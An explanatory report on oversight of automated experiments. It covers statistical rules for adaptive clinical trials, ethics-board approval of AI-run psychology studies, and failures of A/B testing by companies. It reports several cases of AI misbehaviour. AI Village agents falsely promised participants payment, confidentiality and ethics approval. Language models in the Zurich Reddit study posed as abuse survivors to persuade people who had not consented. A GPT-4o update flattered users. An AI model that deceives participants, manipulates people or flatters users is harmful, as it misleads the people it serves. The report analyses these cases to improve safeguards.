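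It may seem odd that the false-positive rate can be known when the committee's choice is not. One solution is to analyse the patients before and after the look separately, and combine the results with weights that people fixed in advance:

Z = √w₁ Z₁ + √w₂ Z₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1

If the treatment has no effect, Z₂ is a fresh draw from the same bell curve however many patients the committee chose, so Z follows that curve too. The error rate is therefore correct whether the committee followed the rule, ignored it or chose the number at random.

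Keeping the planned weights wastes some information if the committee changes the size of the second group. Suppose the plan was for 100 patients before the interim analysis and 100 after, with equal weights, and the committee raises the second group to 300. The first 100 patients still count for half, though they are now only a quarter of the total. The 400 patients provide as much information as 373 would in an ordinary trial, a loss of about 7%. If the committee raised the second group to 900 instead, the loss would be 20%.

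Other methods control the error rate only if the committee follows the stopping rule exactly. Suppose a company commits to stopping the trial if the standardised result halfway through is below 1. This rule stops some trials of useless drugs that would later have succeeded by luck, so the company can lower the final threshold from 1.96 to about 1.85 and still pass only 2.5% of useless drugs. If the committee always let the trial continue, 3.2% would pass. ICH therefore prefers advisory rules for stopping early when a drug looks ineffective. These keep the threshold at 1.96, so the committee can overrule them without raising the error rate above 2.5%.

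The committee looks after groups of patients, but each patient also needs individual oversight. Under ICH's good clinical practice guideline, E6(R3), whose main text became final in January 2025, an investigator who delegates tasks remains responsible for supervising them, and a qualified doctor is responsible for participants' medical care. An investigator may also depart from the protocol to remove an immediate hazard. If an algorithm assigns a dose that looks dangerous for a particular patient, the doctor can refuse to give it, and the algorithm's choice would be a poor defence for giving it anyway.

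### Is the burden too heavy?

Companies mostly welcomed E20 but objected to how thoroughly they would have to defend adaptive designs. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, counts 22 sets of comments to the European Medicines Agency. In EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026), the drug industry federation EFPIA complains that the draft treats all adaptive designs as poorly understood, even common ones that only allow early stopping. It argues that companies should often have to justify *not* adapting, because a trial without interim analyses may keep giving patients a useless drug until the end. Eglovitch also reports that ACRO, which represents companies that run trials under contract, wants the amount of analysis to match the scale of the adaptation, partly to help smaller firms.

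Regulators argue that an adaptive trial has more ways to go wrong, and that some of them can't be repaired afterwards. For example, a company can't make doctors forget an interim result, although it can correct a biased estimate. Regulators also need to compare applications, and the *ICH E20 Public Consultation* (2025), a British government notice, attributes uncertainty about these trials to a lack of common principles.

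EFPIA seems right about simple designs. ICH says that a well-planned option to stop early may add very little uncertainty, so there seems little reason to require an elaborate defence of it. Comparing fixed designs with adaptive ones would also take little work and might spare some patients a pointless treatment. The heavier burden looks justified for a trial that changes its doses, which patients it enrols and their odds of getting each treatment all at once, since nobody can work out its error rate from a standard table.

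On one point, the industry wants tighter rules than the regulators do. EFPIA objects to the draft's repeated use of "anticipated" rules that a committee may set aside, because this makes it unclear whether a design is fully specified. It adds that methods allowing this freedom may be so conservative that the trial loses the efficiency it was designed for. The 7% loss in the example above is modest, but the 20% loss gives the complaint some support. Still, an unforeseen safety problem is a good reason to accept some inefficiency.

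### Can an AI agent be prespecified?

People can fix a rule in advance without fixing its outputs. With the dose-finding and toothbrush algorithms, they could calculate beforehand how the software would respond to any given data, or how likely each response would be.

Companies could therefore simulate the whole trial. ICH suggests that they may need 100,000 or more simulated trials per scenario to estimate the false-positive rate. If the true rate is 2.5%, an estimate from that many simulations will usually be within 0.1 percentage points of it, whereas an estimate from 1,000 could be off by a full point. Companies should also document the algorithms and make the random numbers reproducible.

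An AI agent could meet some of these requirements. The company could freeze the model, its instructions and the format of the data, and give the agent a short list of options. The agent's answers might vary from run to run, but so do assignments under Thompson sampling, and simulations can account for that variation. If each decision cost 10 cents, 100,000 simulated trials with one decision each would cost $10,000, which a drug company could easily afford.

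Simulation scenarios would be much harder to choose for an AI agent than for a formula. A formula takes a few numbers, so a company can test a fine grid of plausible values. If an agent also reads doctors' notes and new journal articles, there is no comparable grid, and a phrase such as "probably unrelated" in one safety report might change its recommendation. The simulated error rate would then describe the agent's behaviour only with the kinds of text the company invented for the simulations.

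Fixed weights avoid part of this difficulty. They keep the error rate correct however the committee chooses the second group's size, so they would also work if an agent chose it. If the agent also chose among doses, the company would need a further correction. These methods weaken the statistical objection to a reasoning agent, at least for one or two planned decisions in a trial.

However, the protection fails if the agent reads too much. In a cancer trial that measures survival, for example, 150 patients might still be alive at the halfway look, with scans showing which tumours are shrinking. If the agent uses those scans to decide whether to extend the trial, it is using clues about deaths that belong to the second half of the data, so Z₂ is no longer a fresh draw. ICH warns that this can raise the false-positive rate even with methods designed for adaptive trials. The same problem arises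 with committees, but an agent's main attraction is that it can take in everything, and here people would have to decide in advance what to keep from it.

A correct error rate also does not show that the agent chose well, as the coin-tossing committee illustrates. Nobody can simulate a human committee's judgement either, but regulators accept it because the members have relevant expertise, a written charter and no role in running the trial. Until there is similar evidence about an agent's judgement, it would be safer for the agent to advise the committee than to replace it.

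If the model retrains on the trial's data by a written procedure, the company can simulate that procedure. But if a supplier replaces the model halfway through, the simulations no longer describe the system making the decisions, even if the new model is better. The company should keep the same version until the trial ends, which may require holding its own copy, since suppliers retire old models.

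Recent guidance on AI supports the same conclusion but doesn't settle the question. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug decisions, the FDA asks companies to define a model's exact role and to supply more evidence when more depends on the model. It gives the example of a model that alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for monitoring. The FDA considers this high risk because a mistake could leave someone without help during a life-threatening reaction, and nothing but the model informs the decision. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten shared principles, which also call for a clear role and for attention to the model throughout its use. Eglovitch reports that ACRO has asked ICH to consider how future adaptive methods could meet the same standards of prespecification.

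The requirements are looser in exploratory trials, the early ones that look for a suitable dose or group of patients. ICH says it may be enough for the protocols of these trials to describe general principles instead of a specific rule, because later trials will usually check the findings. An agent would fit most easily into exploratory trials, but these are also the trials in which people know least about what a dose will do, and a later trial cannot undo an overdose. Before the trial begins, a company that lets an agent choose doses would still need to fix the usual dose-finding limits and decide which side effects would halt the trial.

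## How can an ethics board approve interventions that an AI has not yet chosen?

An ethics board can approve a range of interventions instead of a list, as long as it can judge the worst one in the range before the system picks any. American rules seem to allow this, and researchers at Stanford and Princeton have run AI-chosen experiments on hundreds of people under such approvals. Approval gets much harder when the system writes its own messages to participants, because nobody can predict its worst message.

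The planning rules for adaptive trials exist mainly to make results reliable, whereas an ethics board's job is to protect participants. Ethics boards also review far more than drug trials, including the short online psychology studies that AI agents can now run almost by themselves.

### What the American rules ask

The main American rules are called the Common Rule because many federal agencies share them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that the rules date from 1991, that sixteen departments and agencies revised them in 2017, and that they govern federally supported research on people. They usually don't cover experiments that a company pays for and runs on its own customers.

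The text is in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the Department of Health and Human Services. A board needs at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other connection to the institution. Before approving a study, the board has to find that:

- the researchers have kept risks low, by using a sound design and not exposing anyone to risk unnecessarily;
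- the remaining risks are reasonable, given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge;
- the selection of participants is fair;
- the researchers will obtain informed consent, unless the board waives it;
- the researchers have suitable plans, where needed, for monitoring safety and protecting privacy.

A board could make these findings about a range of interventions, without a list of every question, picture or dose, but each finding would have to hold for anything the system might choose. Suppose an agent may ask volunteers any of 1,000 questions, of which 999 concern the weather and one concerns suicide attempts. The average question is harmless, but the board would still have to consider the risk to a volunteer who is asked about suicide attempts.

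A study involves *minimal risk* if the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. A single experienced reviewer can approve many such studies, and the board need not review them again each year unless it decides to. That works well for a laboratory that runs a few experiments a year under one approval, but an AI agent could run hundreds before anyone on the board looked again. For an agent, the board would do better to set a maximum number of experiments or a review date.

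Informed consent includes an explanation of the study's purpose, procedures, risks and benefits. According to the Congressional Research Service, a board may waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research would not be practicable without the waiver.

Some studies are exempt from most of these requirements. The exemption most relevant to the work of AI agents covers *benign behavioural interventions*, such as playing an online game or solving puzzles in a noisy room. The participants must be adults who agree beforehand, and the intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect. Privacy conditions also apply. A study that deceives participants qualifies only if they agreed in advance to be misled.

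The exemption also requires that the investigator have "no reason to think" participants will find the intervention offensive or embarrassing. When an agent picks the interventions, an investigator could meet this requirement simply by not reading them. It would be perverse to exempt a study because of the investigator's ignorance, so a sensible reviewer would ask what the investigator had done to find out what the agent might produce.

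The provision that matters most for AI systems is HHS's requirement that researchers get the board's approval before changing an approved study, except when they must remove an apparent immediate hazard to a participant. Showing participants a new pair of coin-flip sequences counts as a change if the protocol names two particular sequences, but not if it allows "any two sequences of up to eight flips" and the new pair fits that description. A board can therefore give an agent a good deal of freedom by approving a protocol that describes the interventions broadly.

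The hazard exception gives an agent little freedom to choose new interventions. An agent that noticed a participant in distress could stop the session at once, but it could not then try a new, gentler version on the next participant, because stopping would already have removed the hazard.

A protocol can also be too vague to approve. The Common Rule lets agencies fund a project before the researchers know how they will involve people, but nobody may take part until a board has reviewed actual plans. "The agent will design suitable experiments" is closer to a missing plan than to a defined range of interventions.

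### Equipoise with many treatments

The usual justification for assigning patients at random in clinical trials is *equipoise*, or uncertainty about which treatment is better. If the individual doctor has to be uncertain, equipoise hardly ever lasts, because a single recovery can lead the doctor to favor one treatment. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that trials should depend instead on *clinical equipoise*, or honest disagreement in the expert medical community. In the earlier example of Thompson's rule, the algorithm put the probability that treatment B was better at 81% after twenty patients. A doctor who believed that figure would no longer be undecided, but results from twenty patients would not settle a disagreement among specialists, so on Freedman's view the trial could continue.

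When a system can choose from a range of treatments, equipoise has to hold for every option and every kind of patient who might receive it. Suppose a trial has twelve options, made up of four drugs at three doses each. Specialists might consider eleven of them worth trying in anyone, but agree that the highest dose of one drug is wrong for people with kidney disease. The board should insist on removing that option for those patients rather than rely on the algorithm to avoid it, since some algorithms favour the options with the least data. If an agent proposes a thirteenth option that specialists have never considered, there is no expert disagreement to justify assigning it, and it would first need the usual evidence of safety.

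Equipoise can also end during a trial, which is one reason to have a data monitoring committee. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argued in 2003 that equipoise confuses research with treatment. They thought boards should ask whether the risks are justified and whether the researchers are exploiting anyone. Their standard is closer to the Common Rule, which does not mention equipoise, and it suits psychology experiments better, since nobody in them goes without a treatment.

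In the United States, an institutional animal care and use committee reviews the species and number of animals in a proposed experiment, the pain involved and whether researchers could avoid that pain. Significant changes, such as a more invasive procedure, need the committee's approval. Federal guidance from 2014 allows committees to write policies in advance that let a veterinarian authorise some changes, for instance to an anaesthetic or an experimental drug. This is close to approving a set of permitted interventions, with a veterinarian checking each departure from the original plan. An AI system that chose doses for mice could work under such a policy, but the software would also have to enforce a limit on the number of animals.

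### Coin flips at Stanford

The clearest example of an approved range is *auto-psych*, a Stanford project on why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others. Most people think HTTHHHTH looks more random than HTHTHTHT, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either. AI agents wrote theories of these judgements as computer programs, then ran experiments to decide between them.

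For each experiment, an agent proposed 100 to 300 pairs of sequences. Software scored them by expected information gain, the measure used in the chemistry example, and kept about 32. Another agent built and published a web page and recruited 40 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants chose the sequence in each pair that looked more random. The whole task took them about three and a half minutes, and they each received a dollar. The agents then used the answers to revise their theories and design the next experiment.

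The agents did this nine times, in three separate runs of three experiments each. Collecting the data took between 25 and 48 minutes per experiment, so waiting for a board to approve each one would have taken far longer than running it. In every run the agents found a theory that predicted people's answers better than the four adapted from earlier research, though in one run the improvement was slight.

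There are 510 sequences of one to eight coin flips, which make about 130,000 pairs, and the number of ways to choose 32 of those pairs is roughly 1 followed by 128 zeros. Yet a board member could understand the risk in a minute, because every possible experiment consists of strings of the letters H and T. A large set of permitted experiments is not a problem for a board if the experiments are all alike in the ways that could hurt somebody.

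The agents could choose only the sequences, so they had no control over the parts that could have hurt people. Software inserted a consent page with the approved wording, and participants had to click "I agree" before they saw anything the agent had made. The agent's instructions prohibited it from writing or paraphrasing consent text and from making its own instructions page look like a second consent form. One edit to the agent's instructions is labeled "prevent models from adding a second consent form", which suggests that an earlier version had added one. A program also checked the finished page and rejected it if it broke the rules.

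People introduced a contradiction into the template when they merged two versions of the instructions. One passage told the agent to randomise which sequence appeared on the left, and another showed it how to build a page without randomisation. The researchers inspected the agent's code and found that it had always randomised. Nobody could have come to harm, but in a riskier study such a contradiction might have left the agent to guess which version the board had approved. Because the template serves as a protocol, somebody should check it as carefully as one.

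All nine experiments ran under a protocol that Stanford's IRB had approved. The paper doesn't say whether the board knew that an agent would choose the pairs. The board's knowledge of this probably made no difference to the participants. In a riskier study, though, a board would need to know that software was enforcing the limits before it could ask how well the software worked.

### Product ratings at Princeton and ready-made tests in Australia

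*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a similar system at Princeton with a slightly wider range. Participants chose between two made-up products using ratings from experts whose accuracy was stated. The agents decided how many experts there were, how accurate each one was, what rating scale they used, and which products to compare. People fixed the rest, including the two-way choice, the lack of feedback after each answer and a maximum of 100 trials per participant. A program rejected any design outside these limits. There were two runs of ten experiments each, with 25 participants per experiment and 500 in all.

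The paper lists no maximum number of experts among its limits, so an agent could apparently have proposed a page with fifty of them. That would have been tedious, but a participant could not have faced more than 100 such choices, and the session timed out after 20 minutes. Caps like these are useful to a board because they limit what participants go through even when the board can't foresee everything an agent might propose.

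The Princeton approval was broad. Its title was "Towards a unified understanding and reliable estimation of cognitive processes", and the consent screen described the purpose as studying human performance in simple computerised tasks. The screen also listed mild fatigue or boredom as possible risks and included a notice that participants could withdraw at any time. This wording was accurate whichever products the agents chose to compare.

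Jagadish and colleagues do not mention telling participants that an AI system had designed the questions. Under the Common Rule, people should receive the information that a reasonable person would want when deciding whether to take part. Few people would refuse to compare imaginary products because a machine had picked the numbers, but many would want to know if a machine was choosing arguments to change their political views. A board therefore can't make a single decision about disclosure that covers all AI-run studies.

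Before recruiting anyone, AutoCog simulated each proposed experiment to see whether 25 participants would be enough to tell the two theories apart. An agent could try up to three experiments, with up to four ways of measuring the result for each. If none passed, the system ran the last one anyway. This should have concerned a board more than the choice of products, because a board has to find that the design is sound and that the knowledge gained justifies any risk. Here an uninformative experiment would waste about seven minutes of each participant's time, but in a study with needles or electric shocks, the default should be to run nothing if no design passes.

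An Australian company, Explore Science, gave its system less control over what participants would see. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Bellberry Human Research Ethics Committee approved the studies and the system could use only tools with ethics approval. These were two established tests, one of visual memory and one of mentally rotating shapes, and a questionnaire about mental imagery. People had assembled them into a single web experiment that already contained the participant information and consent form.

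The system could still choose its hypothesis, the number of participants and eligibility criteria such as age and eyesight. It then prepared a draft study for 288 people on Prolific. The software could have launched the study with one more command, but a person checked the settings and launched it. Two experimenters were available throughout to handle messages from participants.

A board can easily overlook the system's choice of how many participants to recruit. If a test upsets one person in a hundred, doubling the sample will upset twice as many people, even if the test stays the same. The system's second study would ideally have had 120 participants and its third 566, but both reused answers from the first study instead of recruiting anyone. This left the third study with about half the ideal amount of data. Reuse spares people the trouble of taking part, but these participants had agreed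 before the system generated the later questions. The Common Rule would probably allow this, because it does not cover the study of existing data that researchers cannot link to a person. A consent form for an AI-run campaign should still say that the system may use participants' answers to study new questions.

### Promises the agents could not keep

AI Village, a public project by AI Digest, gives AI agents their own computers, internet access and a group chat. In 2025 the organisers asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to design, run and write up an experiment on people without a template or an ethics board.

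The agents decided to study how much people trust recommendations from AI. They planned 18 experimental conditions and 126 participants, or seven per condition, according to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a timeline that another AI model summarised and that may contain mistakes. After two weeks they had 39 participants and no conditions. The survey collected the last digit of each person's birth year and, according to Tekofsky in *Research Robots*, asked people how they felt about that digit. The digit was supposed to determine each person's condition, but the agents never built the step that used it.

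More worryingly, the agents' early plans promised participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which the agents had. GPT-5 also drafted its own survey, which falsely mentioned payment and an ethics review board, but never showed it to anyone. The agents presumably picked up these claims from real consent forms, where they are usually true.

The only ethical oversight came from the organisers, who watched the agents and sent them three messages to stop them misleading participants. One organiser pointed out that the agents could not promise confidentiality because everything in AI Village is public. The agents then removed the promise and warned people that anyone could read their answers, but this correction depended on somebody reading along at the right time.

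A questionnaire about trust in AI is mild enough that the Common Rule might well have exempted it, if the rule had applied. Still, 39 people gave their time to an experiment that could not answer its question. Tekofsky observes that the agents could design a good experiment but could only carry out a bad one. A board that read only the plan would therefore have approved an experiment that the agents never ran. When an agent builds a study, somebody should go through the finished version as a participant would and check that people end up in the right conditions.

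These models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably assign the conditions. But a more capable agent might write false promises more convincingly. The Stanford team avoided this problem by never letting its agents write the consent page.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been experimenting on its members. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds in a real debate. Over about four months, they used ordinary-looking accounts to post more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Nobody they tried to persuade had agreed to take part or knew that the comments came from a machine, and the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments.

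For one group of posts, a second model guessed each poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views from their posting history, and the first model used these guesses to shape its argument. In some comments the model also claimed false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor.

The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. The model might otherwise have objected to profiling strangers without their consent, but it had no way to check whether they had consented. Stanford's arrangement was safer because participants could not reach the experiment without going through the consent page, whatever anyone had told the agent.

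A researcher read every comment before posting it, which amounts to literal per-experiment approval, but comments with false identities were still posted. The researchers said the check was meant to keep out harmful content, and someone reading for that purpose may see nothing wrong with a comment written as if by a sympathetic survivor. The study also lacked consent, which reviewing the comments could not provide.

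A university ethics committee had considered the project beforehand, called it exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. The university later said the advice was not legally binding. The moderators said that the committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on general values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without returning to the committee. The Common Rule, which did not apply in Switzerland, would have required approval before such a switch.

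The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the experiment. They argued that the subject's importance to society justified it, and that they could not have tested persuasion realistically on people who knew about the AI. Their unpublished draft reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones.

The researchers had a point about realism, since people who know they are arguing with a machine may well react differently. But there were gentler ways to study the question. OpenAI had already tested its models on old posts from the same forum, asking human evaluators to judge how persuasive the replies were, though that method cannot show whether the original poster would have changed their mind. The researchers could also have recruited people who agreed that they might be misled, which the American exemption for benign studies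 explicitly allows. These participants might have been more suspicious than ordinary Reddit users, but the researchers could have spread the debates over several weeks so that nobody knew which opponent was artificial.

It is doubtful whether an American board should have waived consent. The study may have met one condition for a waiver, because full disclosure might have made it impracticable. It is less clear that the study met another condition, that the risk be minimal. People meet liars online in daily life, but a survivor of abuse might have confided in an invented survivor and learned months later that the sympathy came from an experiment.

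The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Its ethics committee initially thought stopping publication would be disproportionate, because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. After widespread criticism, the researchers decided not to publish. The university said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. Reddit banned the accounts, threatened legal action, and called the experiment wrong "on both a moral and legal level".

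### What a board can approve as a range

A board can approve a range of interventions in advance if it can describe everything the AI agent may do to a participant, if it finds even the worst of it acceptable, and if a person or system other than the agent enforces those limits. The Stanford and Princeton experiments seem to meet this standard, regardless of what their boards knew about the agents.

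| | Within an approved range | Back to the board |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Any item that fits a fixed template | A new topic, or free text in place of the template |
| Burden | Any task, dose or discomfort up to a stated maximum per person | Anything above the maximum, or a new kind of discomfort |
| Participants | Adults who meet stated criteria, up to a stated number | Children, patients or any other group the board did not consider |
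| Consent | The approved text, which software inserts | New wording, or skipping consent |
| Deception | A specific deception that the board has reviewed | Any other false statement, such as an invented identity |
| Personal data | The answers that people knowingly give | Guessing people's traits or reading their posting history |

The maximum burden has to apply to each person over the whole campaign, not just to each experiment. The Stanford team did not exclude previous participants, so somebody might have judged coin flips three times in an afternoon, which is harmless. But if an agent were studying how people respond to upsetting photographs, a limit of ten per experiment would do little to protect someone who joined six experiments.

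Free-text messages are especially hard to approve in advance, because a board cannot find the worst message by reading examples. Suppose one message in a thousand would seriously upset its recipient. A board that read 50 sample messages would have a 95% chance of seeing none of these, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the agent then sent 10,000 messages, about ten would seriously upset someone. A filter could catch some of them, but the board would have the same difficulty testing the filter.

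A board could let an agent choose its own messages in a conversation about choosing a holiday, with adults who know they are talking to an AI and can leave at any time, because even a bad message would probably do little damage. It could allow twenty participants at first and require a report before the next two hundred. For a conversation about abuse or suicide, the board should approve the exact wording or require a qualified person to be ready to step in during each session. If an agent would try to change people's beliefs without their knowledge, the board should not approve a range of interventions in advance. It would need to see the particular deception and the reasons for it.

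A new version of the language model may also take a study outside the range of interventions the board approved. Swapping the model behind the Stanford system would not matter much to participants, since the template would still allow only coin flips. But if a board has approved free conversation based on tests with one model, the researchers should return to the board before switching to another.

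Finally, someone has to check whether a study has gone outside its approved range. HHS's text already requires boards to have a procedure for deciding which projects need someone other than the researchers to confirm that nothing important has changed. It also lets boards send an observer. Boards could use both powers for AI-run campaigns by having an outsider compare the system's log with the approved limits after the first few experiments. In the Zurich case, anyone who had compared the new personalised comments with the plan the moderators described would have seen the difference at once.

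## What has gone wrong in automated tests on customers and users?

Companies have mostly gone wrong by measuring the wrong thing, so a worse product scored better in the test. Some have also run tests that customers resented once they found out, such as showing two shoppers different prices for the same eggs. Both failures can happen without advanced AI, but automation makes a misleading result more dangerous because software can act on it before anyone checks whether it makes sense.

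### Testing without a board

Most company experiments never go before an ethics board, because the Common Rule usually applies only to federally supported research. The rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so a shop's test of whether a green button sells more shoes than a blue one would probably not qualify even if the government paid for it. The shop must still obey consumer-protection law, which forbids unfair and deceptive practices, but regulators mostly enforce that law after the fact, whereas an ethics board reviews a study before anyone takes part.

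In a fixed A/B test, an online shop might send half its visitors to the old checkout page and half to a new one for two weeks. Someone then reads the results and decides which page to keep. A more automated system shifts visitors towards whichever page is doing better while the test is still running, often by Thompson sampling, a rule that some clinical trials also use.

This usually earns the shop more during the test, since fewer visitors get the worse page. But when the traffic shifts by itself, the new page gradually becomes the normal one without anyone having to approve it. At the end of a fixed test, somebody has to look at the results before the new page goes to everyone, and may notice something odd.

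Some software also designs the tests. Instacart's *Empowering world class brands and retailers*, an advertisement for the grocery company's pricing tools, says AI allows price experiments to be "automatically designed, deployed, and evaluated". The prices move only within controlled ranges, so this resembles campaign approval in chemistry, except that the experiments are on shoppers.

### A search engine that did better by getting worse

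*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Those users made over 10% more queries each, and revenue per user rose by over 30%. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue from them, so the broken version did very well by these measures.

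People who had not found what they wanted searched again, and the advertisements looked more useful next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which brings in more money until the customers go elsewhere. They break the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

Suppose each user has ten sessions, or spells of searching, a month and makes two queries in each, for a total of 20. The bug raises the average to 2.2 queries per session, so the monthly total rises 10% to 22. If frustrated users later cut back to eight sessions a month, the total falls to 17.6, which is 12% lower than before the bug. A two-week test would probably detect only the rise.

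Kohavi and colleagues recommend sessions per user as the main measure, because satisfied people come back. Fewer queries per session should count as an improvement if people are finding their answers rather than giving up. The number of users is not a useful measure, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version.

Anyone who looked at the search results would have seen that they were bad. A rule that sent traffic to whichever version earned more would have sent nearly everyone to the broken one, and more data would only have strengthened the evidence that it earned more. A better objective, such as sessions per user, would prevent this, but Kohavi and colleagues found that their estimates of the effect on sessions per user hardly became more precise as a test ran longer. An automatic rule needs quick, clear feedback, so its designers will be tempted to use clicks or revenue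 instead.

Click counts can also be misleading. In another Microsoft experiment, extra code ran whenever a user clicked on a search result. It slowed the site slightly, yet recorded clicks went up, even though users were not clicking more. A browser reports each click to the server as it leaves the page, and some reports get lost. The delay gave more of them time to arrive. An algorithm rewarded for clicks could have learned from this to make the site slower.

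### Groups that were not alike

The two groups in an A/B test should differ only in the version they see. Suppose a shop sends 500,000 visitors to each of two pages, and 5% of each group buy something. The new page crashes on old phones, and 10,000 visitors leave before the software has recorded them. If none of those people would have bought anything, the new page has 25,000 buyers out of 490,000 recorded visitors, or 5.1%, compared with 5.0% on the old one. Thompson's rule would put the probability that the crashing page is better at about 99%.

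Counting the users in each group would reveal the fault. With random assignment, two groups of this size typically differ by about a thousand people, and hardly ever by ten thousand. Kohavi and colleagues say that a ratio of users significantly different from the planned one is a good indication of a bug. The check is harder when software keeps changing how it splits traffic between the groups, because the groups are meant to differ in size. The software has to record the assignment probabilities it intended at each moment and compare the counts with those.

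They also advise companies to run A/A tests continuously, in which both groups see the same thing. About 5% of these tests should show a "significant" difference by chance, and a higher figure means that something is wrong with the system. Reusing groups is one possible cause. Bing sometimes kept the same users together from one experiment to the next, so if a bad test had made them search less, they went on behaving differently during the next test, and the difference was wrongly attributed to that test.

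On advertising platforms, the groups that see each ad differ by design. Facebook first decides at random which ad each person is eligible to see. Its algorithm then chooses who is shown each ad, favouring people it predicts will respond. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, discovered this while helping the City of Detroit recruit staff in 2018. They asked Facebook to test 14 ads on people aged 18 to 40 who lived near the city, and did not ask it to treat men and women differently.

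The ads reached 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw an ad for a domestic violence officer, but only 47.4% of those who saw one with a male patrol officer in the foreground. Of the two charity notices used as controls, one showing children in a classroom had an audience that was 57.0% women, and one showing a sports field had an audience that was 50.8% women. These differences are modest, but gender is one of the few characteristics that the platform reports. The algorithm relies mainly on information that advertisers can't see and so can't correct for.

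Differences between audiences can even reverse a result. Suppose that among people looking for a job, 6% respond to ad A and 5% to ad B, and among everyone else, 2% respond to A and 1.5% to B, so A works better in both groups. If job hunters make up 20% of the people who see A but 80% of those who see B, the overall response is 2.8% for A and 4.3% for B, and the city would choose the worse ad.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common such imbalances are. Most of them work for Meta, which owns Facebook, so they had access to 181,890 A/B tests. They compared the audiences on 86 characteristics per test, and 22% of the differences were larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. In tests that compared an ad with no ad, the figure was 0.16%, because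 the algorithm picks the audience the same way for both groups and the platform withholds the ad from one group only at the last moment.

Burtch and colleagues consider the imbalance useful. An advertiser who plans to run the winning ad on Facebook wants to know how it will do with the audience Facebook would find for it, and the test measures this. Their argument is sound for that advertiser, but Detroit also wanted to use the best message on posters and flyers, where no algorithm selects the readers. Advertisers can nearly remove the imbalance by giving every version identical settings and fixing where the ads appear, but only three of the 181,890 tests met all the conditions.

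### An update that users liked

OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, even though people had noticed something wrong with it. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

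Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, asked experts to talk with the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The test tracked ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and how they used the product. The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although none of them specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test and released the model despite the experts' unease, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

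The A/B test measured whether people liked the replies, not whether the replies were true or good for them. Someone who asks whether to quit a job in a rage may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises the idea. None of the company's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. User approval had also become part of the training reward, so a test based on approval was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to get approval through flattery.

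People made the mistake of releasing the update, but a rule that followed the A/B results would have released it too. The testers' doubts were the only evidence against the update, and a fully automatic system would not have collected them. OpenAI says it will now block a release over such concerns even when the A/B tests look good.

The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen problems in the model's behavior and changed its instructions. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day, but this could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

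### Five prices for a dozen eggs

In September 2025, three American organisations asked volunteers to fill identical baskets at the same moment on Instacart, which lets people order groceries from shops such as Safeway and Costco. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 437 people took part in five tests, each at a different shop. The researchers left out incomplete and incorrect records and analysed the other 193.

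About three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price. At a Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. When an item's price varied, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Basket totals varied by about 7%. Age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart did not explain the differences, which is consistent with software assigning the prices at random.

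The organisations used the 7% figure to calculate that the tests could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. Carroll reports in *Instacart's controversial pricing experiment is now off the menu* that Instacart disputed this estimate. It looks too high for an ordinary family. The most expensive basket at each shop cost between 4% and 8% more than the cheapest, so a difference of $1,200 would arise only if one family got roughly the highest total every week and another got the lowest. Short, random tests would rarely treat a family so consistently. In one test, even the shopper with the cheapest basket had the highest price for peanut butter.

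Instacart replied that the tests were limited, short and random, used no personal or demographic data, and that most customers saw the standard price. It also said that only ten retailers took part and that shops have always tested prices. They have, but customers in a physical shop can all read the same shelf label. On its website, Instacart had said of its pricing software, "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

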